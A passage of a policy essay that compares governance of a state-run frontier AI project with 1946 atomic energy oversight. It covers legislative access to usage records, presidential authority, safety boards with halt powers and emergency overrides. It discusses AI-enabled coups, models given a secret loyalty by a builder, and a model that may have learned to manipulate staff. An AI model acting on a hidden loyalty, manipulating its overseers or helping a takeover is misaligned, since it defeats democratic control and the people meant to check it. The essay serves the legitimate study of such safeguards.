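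Separating risk assessment from development is harder for AI because the people who best understand a model's faults are often those who trained it. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a 1983 National Research Council report, mostly on hazardous chemicals, that recommended clearly distinguishing between estimating a risk and deciding what to do about it. The report did not recommend fully separate organizations for the two tasks, because their staff might stop talking to each other. She still wants a separate team, with weekly meetings to share information. Her stricter rule makes sense for a government that thinks it is in a race, since the builders would have a strong motive to underestimate the danger.

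### Secrets for legislators

The Commission had to keep the Joint Committee informed and report to Congress every January and July. Without this information, members would have had to approve funding with as little knowledge of the program as they had during the war. Even with it, the committee came to promote the program.

In 1947, legislators could have learned a lot from a single figure, the number of bombs. No single figure describes what a model has been doing for thousands of users, so legislators overseeing a model would need the record of requests, staff who could interpret it, and permission to run their own tests. Nobody could read millions of entries, so the staff would probably need an AI model to search them, and it should not be the model under inspection.

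The committee's members would also need some protection against becoming promoters themselves. Congress could limit how long they serve and give the same records to a second committee that has no role in the model's budget. Letting more people read the records increases the risk of leaks. That risk is worth taking for records of how officials use the model, but less so for the weights, which legislators don't need to see.

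### A law that expects revision

Congress correctly predicted in the 1946 Act that the law would need revision. An official compilation of the Act and its amendments from The President and the Bomb (1975) lists further laws in 1948, 1949, 1950 and 1951. Congress then rewrote the Act completely in 1954.

Eight years is a long time in AI, where a typical leading chip is used for frontier models for about four years. Expiry dates would force Congress to act sooner. But a later Congress might remove good safeguards, especially if the President's party controlled it and the model had already become useful to him. It would therefore be safer to have the powers granted by the law expire and to make the limits on them permanent. Then, if Congress failed to agree on a new law, the government would lose some authority over the model, but the public would keep its protections.

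### A President who controls everything

In two of the three designs in the port example, the President makes the final decision. This works well if a general and a commissioner disagree, but it gives no protection if the President himself wants to do something dangerous or illegal with the model.

Neither side resolved this problem in 1946. The War Department's lawyers wanted a commission that the President could not easily dismiss, and the scientists accepted almost complete presidential control over weapons because they were more worried about the army. Truman chose to use his powers under the final Act cautiously.

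*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the President's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with the position of the people who run AI companies. The President can order a launch from anywhere on Earth, and no other official has to agree. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic cannot kill millions of people in half an hour, but each can release a model that other people might later use to cause harm on that scale. Gibbons reports that members of Congress have proposed limits on the President's power to use nuclear weapons first, that most Americans are uncomfortable with sole authority, and that some other nuclear-armed countries involve more than one person in the decision.

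A state-held system would put both kinds of authority in the same office. Unlike a hydrogen bomb, it could also help a President read a rival's messages, identify the organizers of a protest or draft charges against a thousand officials. A President could order these things without the public noticing.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains why AI could threaten democracy. Anyone who seizes power by force has always needed many other people, such as soldiers to hold the capital and officials to keep the government working, and those people can refuse. If AI systems could do their jobs, a small group could seize power without them. The Commission's custody of the bombs had relied partly on people who could refuse.

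Davidson and his coauthors describe three main dangers. A head of state could replace people with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone involved in building a model could give it a secret loyalty that later users would not detect. A few people could have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's, and use them to plan a takeover or develop weapons. A single government project would make the last danger worse, because it would deliberately concentrate the best model in one place.

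The argument is a forecast. No government can yet run an army without people, and elections, courts and a free press have limited Presidents who had enormous military power. But a President would need to replace only the people most likely to refuse orders. Congress would need to pass the safeguards before a President had such a system, because afterward he could use it against the legislators who proposed them.

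Taking the model away from the President altogether would revive Harold Smith's objection to the May–Johnson bill. A board that nobody could dismiss would be more dangerous with a powerful model than with bombs, since it could use the model to keep itself in office. Courts have also become less willing to let Congress protect officials from dismissal. A better division of authority would let the President stop the model without anyone else's consent but require a second person's consent for certain uses, such as mass surveillance at home or any use against Congress, the courts or an election. The President should not be able to replace that person overnight.

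Belfield proposes a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies. He thinks it would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by one country or a few large companies. An ally that held part of the key to the model could refuse to unlock it for a President who was breaking the law. The partnership would reverse the 1946 Act's exclusion of allies. It would also give foreign governments some control over an American military system, which Congress would find hard to accept even if they were close allies.

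### Safeguards for a single government project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which she means AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of mental work. She asks how to make such a project safer if it happens. Her central proposal is a civilian-led board of technical experts with the legal power, granted by Congress, to stop the project. The project's staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe, before the main training, after it, before using the model internally, and whenever they want to give the model access to more systems, data or computers. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

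Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through one designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model while on duty in case it had learned to manipulate people. Keeping the run stopped would require approval from increasingly senior people, and the board would make the final decision. Staff could also dispute a decision anonymously through a representative. The President could order a halt alone, but only through the designated colleague, because the data center would have no outside connection for a remote switch.

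She cites the Interim Committee of 1945 as a precedent for civilian oversight. It is a poor precedent because the draft bill that came out of its work reserved four of nine seats for military officers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which she also discusses, is a better model because its decisions are binding.

In the port example, this board could have blocked the operation because connecting the model to the internet would expand its access, but it could not have ruled on whether the United States should attack the port. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board to technical safety as far as possible and leaves strategic decisions to the rest of the government, though she admits the two overlap. This limit keeps a small group of technical experts from making foreign policy, but it also means the board might have to approve a system for spying on the President's opponents if that system worked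 reliably.

She calls the concentration of power a serious risk, but her proposal addresses it only by asking planners to prepare for an internal coup. Davidson and his coauthors address more of the risk, though not all of it. They want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, let independent experts check the models for secret loyalties, and share access to powerful systems among several groups that can watch each other. Even Hegseth, who asks for all lawful uses, should accept a model's refusal to help with a coup, because a coup is unlawful. But a President planning one would describe his orders as lawful, and the model would have to recognize that they were not.

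### What the checks cost in time

The military replies that checks take time, as General Nichols argued about the bomb in 1948. A cyberattack can spread in minutes, and a way into an enemy's network can disappear as soon as someone installs an update. A President who had to find a second official before using the model might lose its way into the network, or fail to save an American power grid.

Delay also matters in a race to build the best model. If the board took a week at each of four checkpoints, it would delay each new model by four weeks, about 30 percent of the 93-day lead over the best open-weight model in December 2026. A state-held system might have a larger lead, and some reviews could take place while other work continued, but the reviews would still slow development. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this. She expects that nobody will be able to write a convincing safety case for very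 advanced models in time, so her rules would delay AGI until researchers had better methods.

A government can recover some of the time lost to checks without removing them. In 1959 the US government set up CRITIC, a channel for urgent intelligence warnings. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour, and the State Department now practices delivering one in under ten minutes. A similar channel could carry a custodian's objection to the President just as quickly.

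Congress could also set different rules for different uses. The military could have advance permission to use the model to defend its own networks, where waiting is most dangerous, but would need approval each time it used the model to attack. Eisenhower gave similar advance permission for air defense in 1956, but he also approved the automatic transfer of finished weapons to the military in an emergency, so an exception for defense can come with much broader exceptions.

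The argument from a race depends on knowing how much progress rivals have made. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's haste on mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress. She would therefore keep the people who assess China's progress separate from those who build the model, since the builders could use an alarming estimate to justify going faster.

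An emergency override would answer much of the remaining objection. The President could use the model without the second official's consent for, say, 72 hours, if he signed a written reason and the legislators with access received it immediately. After that, the model would stop accepting the President's orders unless the second official agreed. Three days is enough time to defend a power grid, but it may also be enough to carry out a coup, so the override should not apply to the domestic uses for which the second official's consent matters most.
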